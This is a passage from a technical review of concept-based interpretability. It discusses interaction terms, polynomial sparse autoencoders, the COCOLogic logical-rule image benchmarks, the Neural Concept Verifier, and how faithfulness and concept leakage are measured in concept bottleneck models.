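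Li and Zhang themselves raise a deeper objection. The terms add up to the output for any function, so they might be a mathematical transformation rather than something the network has learned. They argue that if the interactions are real, the same ones should recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task, and should consistently favour the same class. In a network that recognised motorbikes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples they show. They report that such patterns held for most of their tasks, but also describe cases where networks did not learn transferable interactions. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof.

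The group uses "concept" for any set of inputs with a salient interaction, such as the words "green" and "hand" in "he is a green hand", which together mean "beginner". The inputs are words, image regions, table entries or parts of a shape, which an analyst can mask directly. Applying the method to named concepts requires a way to mask the concepts themselves. In a concept bottleneck model, an analyst can replace a concept's score with zero or its average. In an ordinary network, masking "striped" requires erasing stripes from an activation without changing anything else, and errors in the erasure would show up as false interactions.

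The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Ten variables require up to 1,024 runs of the model for each input, and thirty would require more than a billion. This is one reason to group the 2,500 points of a three-dimensional shape into a few parts before looking for interactions.

### Products of features in a sparse autoencoder

Interaction terms can also describe how a network builds its activations. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Engels and colleagues used to find circular features, is a small network with two parts. Its encoder computes how active each feature in a large dictionary is, and its decoder adds up the vectors of the active features to produce an approximation $\hat x$ of the activation $x$:

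$$z = \mathcal S\bigl(\text{ReLU}(E^\top x + b_{\text{enc}})\bigr), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + Dz.$$

The operation $\mathcal S$ sets all but the most active features to zero, and each column of $D$ is the vector for one feature. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. No one chooses the features in advance, so researchers interpret them after training by looking at the inputs that activate them.

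A sparse autoencoder's decoder is a weighted sum, so an active feature always adds the same vector, scaled by its activity. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue that such a sum cannot represent meanings that arise from a combination. In their example, adding "star" and "coffee" cannot distinguish the company Starbucks from a text that mentions both words. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give Starbucks its own feature, but this loses the link to "star" and "coffee".

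PolySAE keeps the linear encoder and adds products of two and three features to the decoder. With 16,384 features there are more than 134 million pairs, so it uses the same shortcut as SPAM. It first computes a shorter vector of weighted sums, $p = U^\top z$. If $q$ is the first few entries of $p$ and $*$ means multiplying entry by entry, the decoder is

$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + C_1 p + \lambda_2\, C_2 (q * q) + \lambda_3\, C_3 (q * q * q).$$

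The matrices $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ map the results back to vectors the size of the activation. Multiplying out $q * q$ gives every pair of features its own vector, built from a limited set of shared directions. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, about 64 entries in $q$ were enough, and the additions increased the parameter count by about 3%.

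Koromilas and colleagues compared the two designs on four language models, with three ways of enforcing sparsity, and found similar reconstruction error. They then predicted which of two classes a text belonged to, using only the single feature that best separated the classes, on tasks such as identifying a language or the sentiment of a review. PolySAE raised the average F1 score by about 8 percentage points. The gain was 11 to 12 points for GPT-2 small but only 1 to 5 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, so it may not carry over to much larger ones.

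The better F1 scores show that the single features became more informative. The evidence about the products of features is weaker. Koromilas and colleagues report that the strength of PolySAE's pair terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the first uses decoder weights and the second uses the covariance of the features' activity, which depends on co-occurrence almost by definition. The low correlation does show that the pair terms do not simply reflect how often features occur together.

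GPT-4o-mini, a language model, also rated 70,000 of the pairs with non-negligible weights. About 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the combined meaning of the two features. In another test, adding PolySAE's vectors for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's activations led it to name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's vectors steered the text better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 combinations. However, this test added the vectors of the two single features, not the vector for their product.

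PolySAE describes how features combine to form an activation, which can differ from how concepts combine to decide a class. The two would coincide if the activation fed directly into a linear output layer, because each logit would be a sum of contributions from single features, pairs and triples. But Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on intermediate layers, and later layers can add interactions or cancel the ones PolySAE finds.

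## Tests on images whose true rule is known

Interaction terms made the bird classifiers of Dubey and colleagues more accurate, but nobody knows the true rule that links a species to its attributes. Researchers can instead label images with a rule they choose and check whether a model follows it. They can also give the model the true concept labels to separate errors in combining concepts from errors in detecting them.

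### Coloured shapes

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, ran a small test of this kind. Each image contains one to four shapes, which are squares or circles and orange or blue. The classifier receives the true form and colour of every shape. In the XOR task, an image belongs to the class if it contains an orange square or a blue circle, but not both. In the counting task, it belongs if exactly one shape is blue. Turan and colleagues generated 5,000 samples, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest:

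| Head | Accuracy on XOR | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.766 | 0.677 |
| MLP with 16 hidden units | 0.953 | 0.982 |

The paper does not report how common each class is, so it is hard to say how much the linear head learned. If the four possible numbers of shapes are equally common and half of all shapes are blue, about 41% of images contain exactly one blue shape. Always answering "no" would then score 0.59 on counting.

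Turan and colleagues also say a linear classifier fails for an illness that requires three of five symptoms. This is true if the illness requires exactly three symptoms, but not if it requires at least three.

A linear head could solve the counting task if "exactly one blue shape" were itself a concept. Turan and colleagues object that such specific concepts are harder to detect and understand, and that each is useless for other tasks.

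### Photographs labelled by logical rules

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduced COCOLogic, which applies the same idea to photographs. It sorts images from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, into ten classes. Three of the class rules are "dog XOR car", "person and (bicycle XOR car)" and "exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus".

The largest class, a couch or chair with at least one person, has 8,252 images, while farm animals in traffic has only 24. COCOLogic keeps a photograph only if it satisfies exactly one rule, which changes what the rules mean in practice. A photograph of a person and a car, with no dog or other vehicle, satisfies all three rules above, so it is left out. A photograph of a car without a dog can be an example of "dog XOR car" only if it also shows another kind of vehicle.

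Such side effects let a model take shortcuts. Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) point out in *COCOLogic-V2* that a bowl alone predicts the class whose rule is "a bowl and at least one animal".

The 2025 paper tested better concept detection with a linear head on COCOLogic. A pretrained detector cuts out individual objects, and a model based on CLIP scores the concepts in each cutout and in the whole image. The method adds up the scores and passes them to the linear head. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 68.8%, so poor detection had caused many of the errors. Using ten cutouts instead of three lowered accuracy to 65.4%, probably because false detections cause errors when a rule counts or excludes objects.

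### Examples close to the boundary

Steinmann and colleagues released COCOLogic-V2 in June 2026. A photograph can now satisfy any number of its ten rules, and a model answers "yes" or "no" for each. Six rules depend only on which objects are present. Two are linearly separable: "a traffic light and a bicycle, bus or train" and "a couch or chair, and no person". The other four involve XOR or an exact number of object types, such as "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza". The last four of the ten rules depend on how many objects of each type there are, for example "exactly three bowls or exactly three cups" and "as many people as surfboards, with at least one of each".

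The dataset also records why each image is positive or negative. Steinmann and colleagues write each rule as an OR of ANDs and treat each AND as a positive variant. They then change one condition or object count in a variant to get a type of near-boundary negative, which only just fails the rule. The rule "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza" has three positive variants, one for each pair. Its four near-boundary types are each object alone and all three together. A photograph with none of the three is far from the boundary.

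The table compares linear and MLP heads trained on concepts from several sources. It gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives) and separate scores for near-boundary examples and positive variants. All figures are percentages averaged over the ten rules.

| Source of concepts | Head | Balanced accuracy | Near-boundary | Positive variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
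| True object labels | Linear | 94.0 | 44.1 | 96.0 |
| True object labels | MLP | 99.6 | 94.3 | 99.6 |
| Mask R-CNN, an object detector | Linear | 88.8 | 42.0 | 89.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | MLP | 92.1 | 48.5 | 92.9 |
| Network trained on concept labels | Linear | 86.0 | 30.8 | 89.6 |
| Network trained on concept labels | MLP | 86.7 | 32.9 | 90.9 |
| CLIP | Linear | 84.7 | 28.1 | 87.8 |
| CLIP | MLP | 86.5 | 27.1 | 92.2 |
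| Deep Concept Reasoner | Logical rules | 82.3 | 48.5 | 76.6 |
| None (ResNet-50) | – | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.5 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that linear heads fail on these rules. The linear head is only slightly worse than the MLP by balanced accuracy, but it wrongly accepts more than half of the examples near the boundary, while the MLP rejects 94.3% of them. Both heads receive the true labels, so detection errors cannot explain the difference.

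### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

The rule "either dog or car" shows how a model can score well without learning the rule. Steinmann and colleagues list these test photographs:

| Contents | Photographs | Correct answer | Answer of "dog or car, or both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no car | 158 | Yes | Yes |
| Car, no dog | 516 | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 19 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 4,307 | No | No |

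A linear head that learns OR correctly classifies every positive and about 4,307 of the 4,326 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 99.8%. Yet it misclassifies every photograph containing both objects, the only case where XOR and OR differ. The four counts add up to 5,000, although the paper gives the test set size as 3,500. Removing 1,500 photographs with neither object would change the balanced accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

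The near-boundary score exposes the problem because it gives each type of example equal weight. For this rule the types are "both" and "neither", so OR scores 0% on one and 100% on the other, which averages to 50%. For the surfing rule, a model that answered "yes" whenever it detected a surfboard would be wrong about only 48 test photographs and have a balanced accuracy above 99%. Its near-boundary score would be 25%, because it would be wrong about three of the four types.

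Giving rare types equal weight also makes the score less precise. Two of the surfing types have only three test photographs each, so one photograph can change the accuracy for its type by 33 points. This imprecision cannot explain a difference of 50 points averaged over ten rules, but small differences between models may be due to chance.

A model can also get a high near-boundary score by answering "no" too often, since all of these examples are negative. The Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a logical rule for each image, ties for the best near-boundary score without true labels. But it accepts only 76.6% of positives, the lowest figure in the table, and its near-boundary score had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across training runs. Part of its advantage over the CLIP models may therefore come from answering "no" more often rather than from better rules. Steinmann and colleagues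 attribute its difficulties to noisy perception and the large number of concepts.

### Noisy concepts cancel the advantage

How much an MLP helps depends strongly on the quality of the concepts. The MLP raises the near-boundary score by 50.2 points with true labels, 6.5 points with Mask R-CNN and 2.1 points with the network trained on concept labels, but lowers it by 1.0 point with CLIP. The object-based method from the 2025 paper gains only 0.1 points, from 31.2% to 31.3%.

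A more flexible head can learn an exception only if the concept scores distinguish it from other cases. If a detector wrongly reports a dog in 5% of the 516 photographs that show only a car, it creates about 26 false examples of "dog and car", more than the 19 real ones. Rejecting every photograph that seems to contain both would then cause more errors than it prevents, so training would tend to favor OR over XOR.

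The results for individual rules fit this explanation. Near the boundary, the models did best on the rule "a couch or chair, and no person", which is linearly separable and usually requires only noticing a person. Object counts did not help much on the counting rules because they were too noisy.

All of these heads were trained to predict the rules' labels, so the experiment does not measure how well a linear explanation describes an existing network, which may not have learned the rule. The ResNet-50, an ordinary image network without concepts, scored only 40.5% near the boundary. If it learned something close to "dog or car" instead of XOR, a weighted sum could describe its behaviour accurately while failing to express the true rule.

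### Learning a rule from 24 photographs

Steinmann and colleagues also selected a smaller set for testing whether a model can infer a rule from a few examples. It provides 8 positive and 16 negative photographs for each rule, followed by 40 test photographs. Vision-language models receive the examples, generate a rule in words, and apply it to each test photograph separately. Wüst and colleagues' method searches for a short program that fits the examples.

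| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear head, true labels | 58.0 |
| MLP, true labels | 62.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1 |
| Program search with Gemma 4 31B | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.5 |
| Program search, true labels | 89.2 |

These scores are for models from the first half of 2026, and later models could score higher. Axios reported the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 (*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) appeared a week later.

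With only 24 photographs to learn from, the MLP loses most of its advantage even when it is given the true concept labels. It can represent the rules, but there are too few examples to determine which rule is correct. Program search does much better with the same labels because it considers only rules that its language can express. It still failed to find some complex rules in the time available, including "exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus".

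Claude Opus 4.7's answer matched the traffic-light rule exactly. For the rule "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza", its answer gave a related theme but missed the counting condition. Program search raised Gemma's score by about 7 points, and true labels raised it by another 17, so recognising the relevant objects was a major obstacle.

In an earlier test on the original COCOLogic, Wüst and colleagues found that program search also helped a stronger model, GPT-5. It scored 78.5% with extended reasoning alone and 84.3% with a little reasoning plus program search. Each figure comes from a single run.

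### Linear and non-linear heads on ordinary benchmarks

The COCOLogic classes were designed to be hard for linear classifiers, so they do not show how often the problem arises elsewhere. Turan and colleagues compared heads on a wider range of datasets, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers. In each row, the linear and non-linear heads use the same concept scores. The next column shows the paper's own method, the Neural Concept Verifier, and the last shows an ordinary network trained on the images.

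| Dataset | Linear head | Non-linear head | Neural Concept Verifier | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 68.6 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100, small images in 100 classes | 75.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, generated scenes | 95.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, generated scenes | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| COCOLogic | 58.8 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

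A non-linear head adds only 0.4 points on ImageNet but 11.3 on COCOLogic, whose classes are built from logical rules. A weighted sum therefore loses a small or moderate amount of accuracy when classes were not built from such rules.

On CLEVR-Hans7, part of the non-linear head's gain over a linear head could come from how the two handle the order of objects. The concept scores come as a list of objects in no fixed order. A linear head has separate weights for each position in the list, whereas the non-linear head's output does not depend on the order. The gain may not come from XOR or counting, because the classes depend on combinations of properties within one object, such as a cube that is both small and metal.

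Greater flexibility can also make a head more vulnerable to misleading patterns. In another version of CLEVR-Hans7, the training scenes contain accidental links between properties and classes that the test scenes lack. When these links were absent, the non-linear head's accuracy fell by 7.4 points and the linear head's by 5.1. The non-linear head was still more accurate on the test scenes, at 90.7% against 85.3%.

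High accuracy with a linear head does not prove that a class is a sum of its named concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. Fully linear models still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

These models compute their concept scores as $W_c h$, where $h$ is the vector that a pretrained network produces for the image. The linear head then multiplies the scores by $W_f$, which gives

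$$W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\,h.$$

A linear concept detector followed by a linear head is a single linear classifier on $h$. With enough varied concepts, the head can recover almost any such classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU to the concept detector and kept the head linear. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the names mattered more. The head still cannot express XOR.

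### The Neural Concept Verifier

A non-linear head can express more rules, but its calculation is harder to read. Turan and colleagues try to limit this cost by allowing the head to use only a few concepts for each image. Their method trains three networks together on the scores from a fixed concept detector:

1. A cooperative prover, nicknamed Merlin, selects a small set of concepts that should lead to the correct class.
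2. An adversarial prover, Morgana, selects a set of the same size that should lead to a wrong class.
3. A non-linear verifier, Arthur, receives only the selected scores and either names a class or abstains.

The method uses Morgana only in training and testing. When it classifies a new image, Merlin selects the concepts that serve as the explanation. For photographs, Merlin selects 32 of 10,000 words and phrases, each with a CLIP score for how well it matches the image.

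*Completeness* is the share of images that the verifier classifies correctly from Merlin's selection. *Soundness* is the share for which Morgana's selection does not lead to a wrong class, either because the verifier is still right or because it abstains. The verifier's training loss combines the two aims:

$$L = (1 - \gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the verifier never trains against misleading selections, and soundness on ImageNet is only 10.4%. In the main experiments, soundness is 99.9%, with little loss of completeness. These figures measure resistance only to the adversary that Turan and colleagues trained, and a stronger adversary might mislead the verifier more often.

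The table above lists the verifier's completeness as its accuracy. The verifier is more accurate than the other non-linear head on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the provers, because the verifier works from CLIP's full set of scores while the other heads receive a version in which most scores are zero. Before Turan and colleagues added the provers, a verifier using all 10,000 scores reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet and 81.4% on COCOLogic. Restricting it to 32 concepts therefore reduced accuracy by about 3, 10 and 6 points respectively. The COCOLogic results are also hard to compare because Turan and colleagues describe their 75.4% as balanced accuracy, whereas *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports the linear head's 58.8% as ordinary accuracy.

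Shorter explanations cost more. With only four concepts per image, completeness on ImageNet falls to 56.0%, and with 64 it rises to 69.0%.

The selected concepts are often sensible. For "cowboy hat", the most frequent were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". But the list shows only which scores the verifier received, not whether it combined them by AND, OR or XOR.

Hiding concepts creates another difficulty for XOR, because the method replaces every unselected score with zero. If zero also means "absent", Morgana could take a photograph with a dog and a car, select "dog" and leave out "car", and the verifier would receive the same scores as for a photograph with only a dog. The verifier therefore cannot accept the dog-only photograph without also accepting the one with both. With CLIP, the scores don't match exactly because an absent object usually has a low score rather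 than zero. Soundness on COCOLogic was 97.9%, so the trained adversary rarely succeeded.

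## The case for keeping explanations linear

The Neural Concept Verifier lists the concepts it used, but a weighted sum also shows how they combine, and anyone can check the result by redoing the addition. A linear head often loses little accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, so researchers have some reason to accept its limits.

### A surrogate that a reader can follow

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja defend linearity as a standard for testing explanations. They study methods that automatically discover concept directions and give each one an importance for each class. To test such an explanation, a researcher needs a surrogate that turns the concept scores into class scores to compare with the network's class scores.

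Their first premise is that the surrogate stands for the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Their second is that a complicated surrogate only moves the unexplained part of that calculation to a later step. They conclude that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, and they choose a weighted sum:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance in the explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), compares these sums with the network's outputs for every class. One version averages the absolute differences between logits. The other takes half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which gives 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for no overlap.

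Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations of known quality. For a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects, they started with the perfect explanation, which is the network's own last-layer weights. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept directions as well. The table compares SURF with two older surrogates. ICE's surrogate reconstructs the activation from the concept scores and runs the network's last layer on the result. ConceptSHAP's does the same but trains an MLP with about a million parameters for the reconstruction. Each cell gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the probability error.

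| Explanation | SURF | ICE | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

With random directions, the MLP still matched the network's class for 97.6% of the images. Random projections of an activation can preserve most of its information, and a large surrogate can use that information regardless of what the "concepts" mean. The MLP probably failed on the perfect explanation because it was poorly trained, since that explanation's scores are enough to calculate the logits. A second version, trained to match the logits, chose the right class only about 6% of the time in every row.

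Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders did best on the object photographs. They matched the network's predicted class 99.2% of the time, but their probability error was 0.195. For a network that estimates people's ages, their average error was 3.7 years. Adding concepts steadily improved only two of the methods, and those gains levelled off.

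SURF applies only to a network's last layer, where the logits are a weighted sum of the activation's entries. In the earlier three-entry network for "exactly one of bed and sofa", the logit is 1 when exactly one of the objects is present and −1 otherwise. An explanation that uses only the third entry as a concept, together with the constant, reproduces these logits exactly. SURF would give this explanation a perfect score even if nobody knew what the third entry meant.

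An explanation that uses only "bed" and "sofa" must fail. The logits have an interaction contrast of −4 and any weighted sum has a contrast of 0, so the absolute errors in the four kinds of room add up to at least 4. If the rooms are equally common, the mean error is at least 1. Two very different explanations reach this minimum:

- Weights of 0 and a constant of 0 suggest that neither object matters, and are wrong by 1 in every room.
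- Weights of 2 and a constant of −1 express "bed or sofa". They are exactly right in three kinds of room and wrong by 4 in the fourth.

SURF therefore detects the failure here but doesn't identify an interaction as the cause. If beds and sofas each appear in 10% of rooms, independently of each other, the second explanation has a mean error of 0.04, which looks almost perfect.

The two premises support simple surrogates, but a simple surrogate need not be linear. A reader can follow a decision tree with two tests more easily than a sum of dozens of concepts. The objection to ConceptSHAP's MLP is weaker against a concept bottleneck model with an MLP head. That head may be hard to understand, but it is part of the model itself rather than an imitation fitted afterwards.

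### Adding compound concepts

Another defence keeps the linear head and enlarges its vocabulary. If each combination of yes/no concepts that gives the answer "yes" becomes a concept of its own, at most one of these new concepts is present in any image, and adding them gives the rule's output. For XOR,

$$\text{score} = (\text{bed without sofa}) + (\text{sofa without bed}).$$

Turan and colleagues objected to the concept "exactly one blue shape" because such specific concepts are hard to detect and are useful for only one task. The same objection applies here.

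Even ordinary concepts can be hard to detect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's features and measured their average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used image collection and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are supposed to explain. For birds, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

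Another problem with compound concepts is that their most informative examples are rare. Only 19 of the COCOLogic-V2 test photographs show both a dog and a car. A detector for "dog without car" that detected any dog would be wrong about those 19 photographs and right about the other 4,981, an accuracy of 99.6%. If the detector for "car without dog" likewise detected any car, the explanation would read as XOR while the model computed OR. The error would have moved from the head, where a reader could find it, to the detectors.

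The number of compounds depends on how many rules the head must be able to express. To express every rule over $n$ yes/no concepts, a linear head needs at least $2^n - 1$ concept scores, of which $n$ are the original concepts:

| Original concepts | Compounds needed for every rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 |

No single task needs every compound concept. One compound is always enough to express a rule, because the rule itself can serve as the concept, but then the explanation only restates the decision. Compounds are most useful when people already have a word for them, such as "bachelor" for "man and not married".

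Interaction terms are compound concepts too. The term −2 × bed × sofa gives a weight of −2 to "bed with sofa". An explanation that is non-linear in one set of concepts is therefore linear in a larger set that includes the compound. In practice, a product is calculated from two scores the reader can see, while a separate compound concept needs its own detector.

### How many concepts a reader can use

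Linear explanations might also suit people better. If readers can handle only a few terms, adding interactions could make an explanation too long to use.

In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran an early experiment on explanation length with 125 online workers. Each participant saw ten images and explanations for four scene classes. Three groups got weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts they saw in each image, while the interface added up the weights. A fourth group got ten example photographs for each class.

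| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people found | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the first three groups, the last column uses the class that scored highest based on the concepts the participant had marked. Guessing would give 25%. When participants later chose between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts.

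People took more time with longer explanations and missed more of the concepts, but their predictions barely changed. The interface did the arithmetic for them, so the experiment measured the effort of finding concepts in an image more than that of combining them.

When the number of concepts rose from 16 to 32, participants took about 1.2 seconds longer for each extra concept. An interaction between two concepts already on the list would require no extra search, only an extra step of reasoning. All the explanations in this experiment were linear, so we can't tell from it how hard that step is.

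In the earlier study by Dubey and colleagues, people predicted a model's output slightly better from seven terms that included about three pairs than from seven single concepts. But the two explanations were of different models. A fairer test would explain one classifier in two ways, with a single interaction or several extra weights, and compare how well people predict its output from each. But under balanced XOR, extra weights on unrelated concepts could never replace the missing interaction.

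A short sum can also depend on the images used to fit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs. With one collection, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind. With the other, they were bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes.

### Information hidden in concept scores

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the class, or about other concepts, that the concept's true value does not. Hard scores can only be 0 or 1, so they can carry little extra information. Soft scores can also take any value in between, so "bed" scores of 0.6 and 1 can carry different information even though both indicate a bed.

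The worry about flexible heads starts from this fact. An MLP can decode complicated patterns in soft scores, so restricting the head to a weighted sum should limit how much hidden information it can use. But a weighted sum can use hidden information too, as these invented scores for XOR show:

| Room | Bed score | Sofa score | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
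| Bed only | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Sofa only | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictions look perfect. A linear head with weights of 1 and a cut-off of 1.3 computes XOR, because each score also contains information about the other object. If a user replaces the scores with the true values, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the same head computes AND.

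Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage about the class with

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I(\hat c_i; y)$ is the mutual information between the predicted score of concept $i$ and the class, or how much the score reduces uncertainty about the class. $I(c_i; y)$ is the same quantity for the concept's true value, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. A second measure captures how much concepts reveal about each other. In eight test settings, average CTL correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost to leakage when true concept values replaced predicted ones.

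The researchers then trained concept bottleneck models with linear heads on three artificial datasets, each with one version of the task where the class was a linear function of the concepts and one where it was not. Even with true concept values, a linear head reached only 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy on the non-linear versions. Across three levels of concept supervision, leakage was higher on the non-linear version in seven of nine comparisons. When the head cannot express the rule, joint training tends to distort the concept scores, much as in the XOR table.

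This result undermines the claim that linear heads protect against leakage, but it doesn't prove that an MLP would leak less, because Parisini and colleagues changed the task and kept the head linear. They recommend first training several heads on the true concept labels, beginning with a linear one. If only the flexible heads do well, the linear head is too simple for the task. If none does well, the list of concepts is incomplete. An incomplete list also increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

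Other measurements suggest that leakage depends more on the concept scores than on the head. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports strong leakage in the Label-Free CBM, whose linear head uses class information from continuous concept scores. The latent class model also has a linear head but showed no sign of leakage in the same tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) even measures leakage with a linear classifier, by testing how well the scores for the least relevant concepts predict the class, compared with those concepts' true values.

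Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used heads with a hidden layer and limited leakage by penalising any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. On one artificial dataset, an ordinary concept bottleneck model's representation removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a relevant feature outside the concept list. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the listed concepts were not enough to determine the class. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty only reduced the figure from 18.5% to 17.6%. A flexible head can therefore work without leakage, but leakage is difficult to remove with real images.

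Converting the scores to 0 or 1 and training the head separately also prevents leakage, whether or not the head is linear. But a low leakage score alone does not show that a model uses its concepts to predict the class. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored 0.0017 on the leakage measure CTL, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes another way to bypass the concepts, which is to give the head extra image features.

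### When two linear layers become one

A linear head can also make the choice of concepts irrelevant. This happens when the concept detector is linear too, as in the models that Tapli and colleagues trained successfully with random strings as concepts. Suppose an activation has two entries, $h_1$ for "bed" and $h_2$ for "lamp", and the best class score is $2h_1 + h_2$. Now replace the concepts with two meaningless ones, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. A head with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 recovers the same classifier:

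$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix is the head and the second is the concept detector. The same substitution works for any concept directions that span the activation space. An explanation in terms of "bed" and "lamp" may still be good if the scores detect these objects, but we cannot tell from accuracy whether they do.

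An MLP head alone does not solve this problem, because its first layer also multiplies the concept scores by a matrix, and that matrix merges with the detector in the same way. The result is an ordinary MLP on the activation, which is even less constrained by what the concepts mean.

Tapli and colleagues therefore put their ReLU in the concept detector. They train the detector to match concept scores from a vision-language model, then train a sparse linear head on its outputs. On ImageNet100, the new model was less accurate than a linear classifier applied directly to the activations (82.3% versus 91.3%). Training the head to imitate that classifier raised the new model's accuracy to 85.5%. Tapli and colleagues caution that researchers still need to check these models for leakage.
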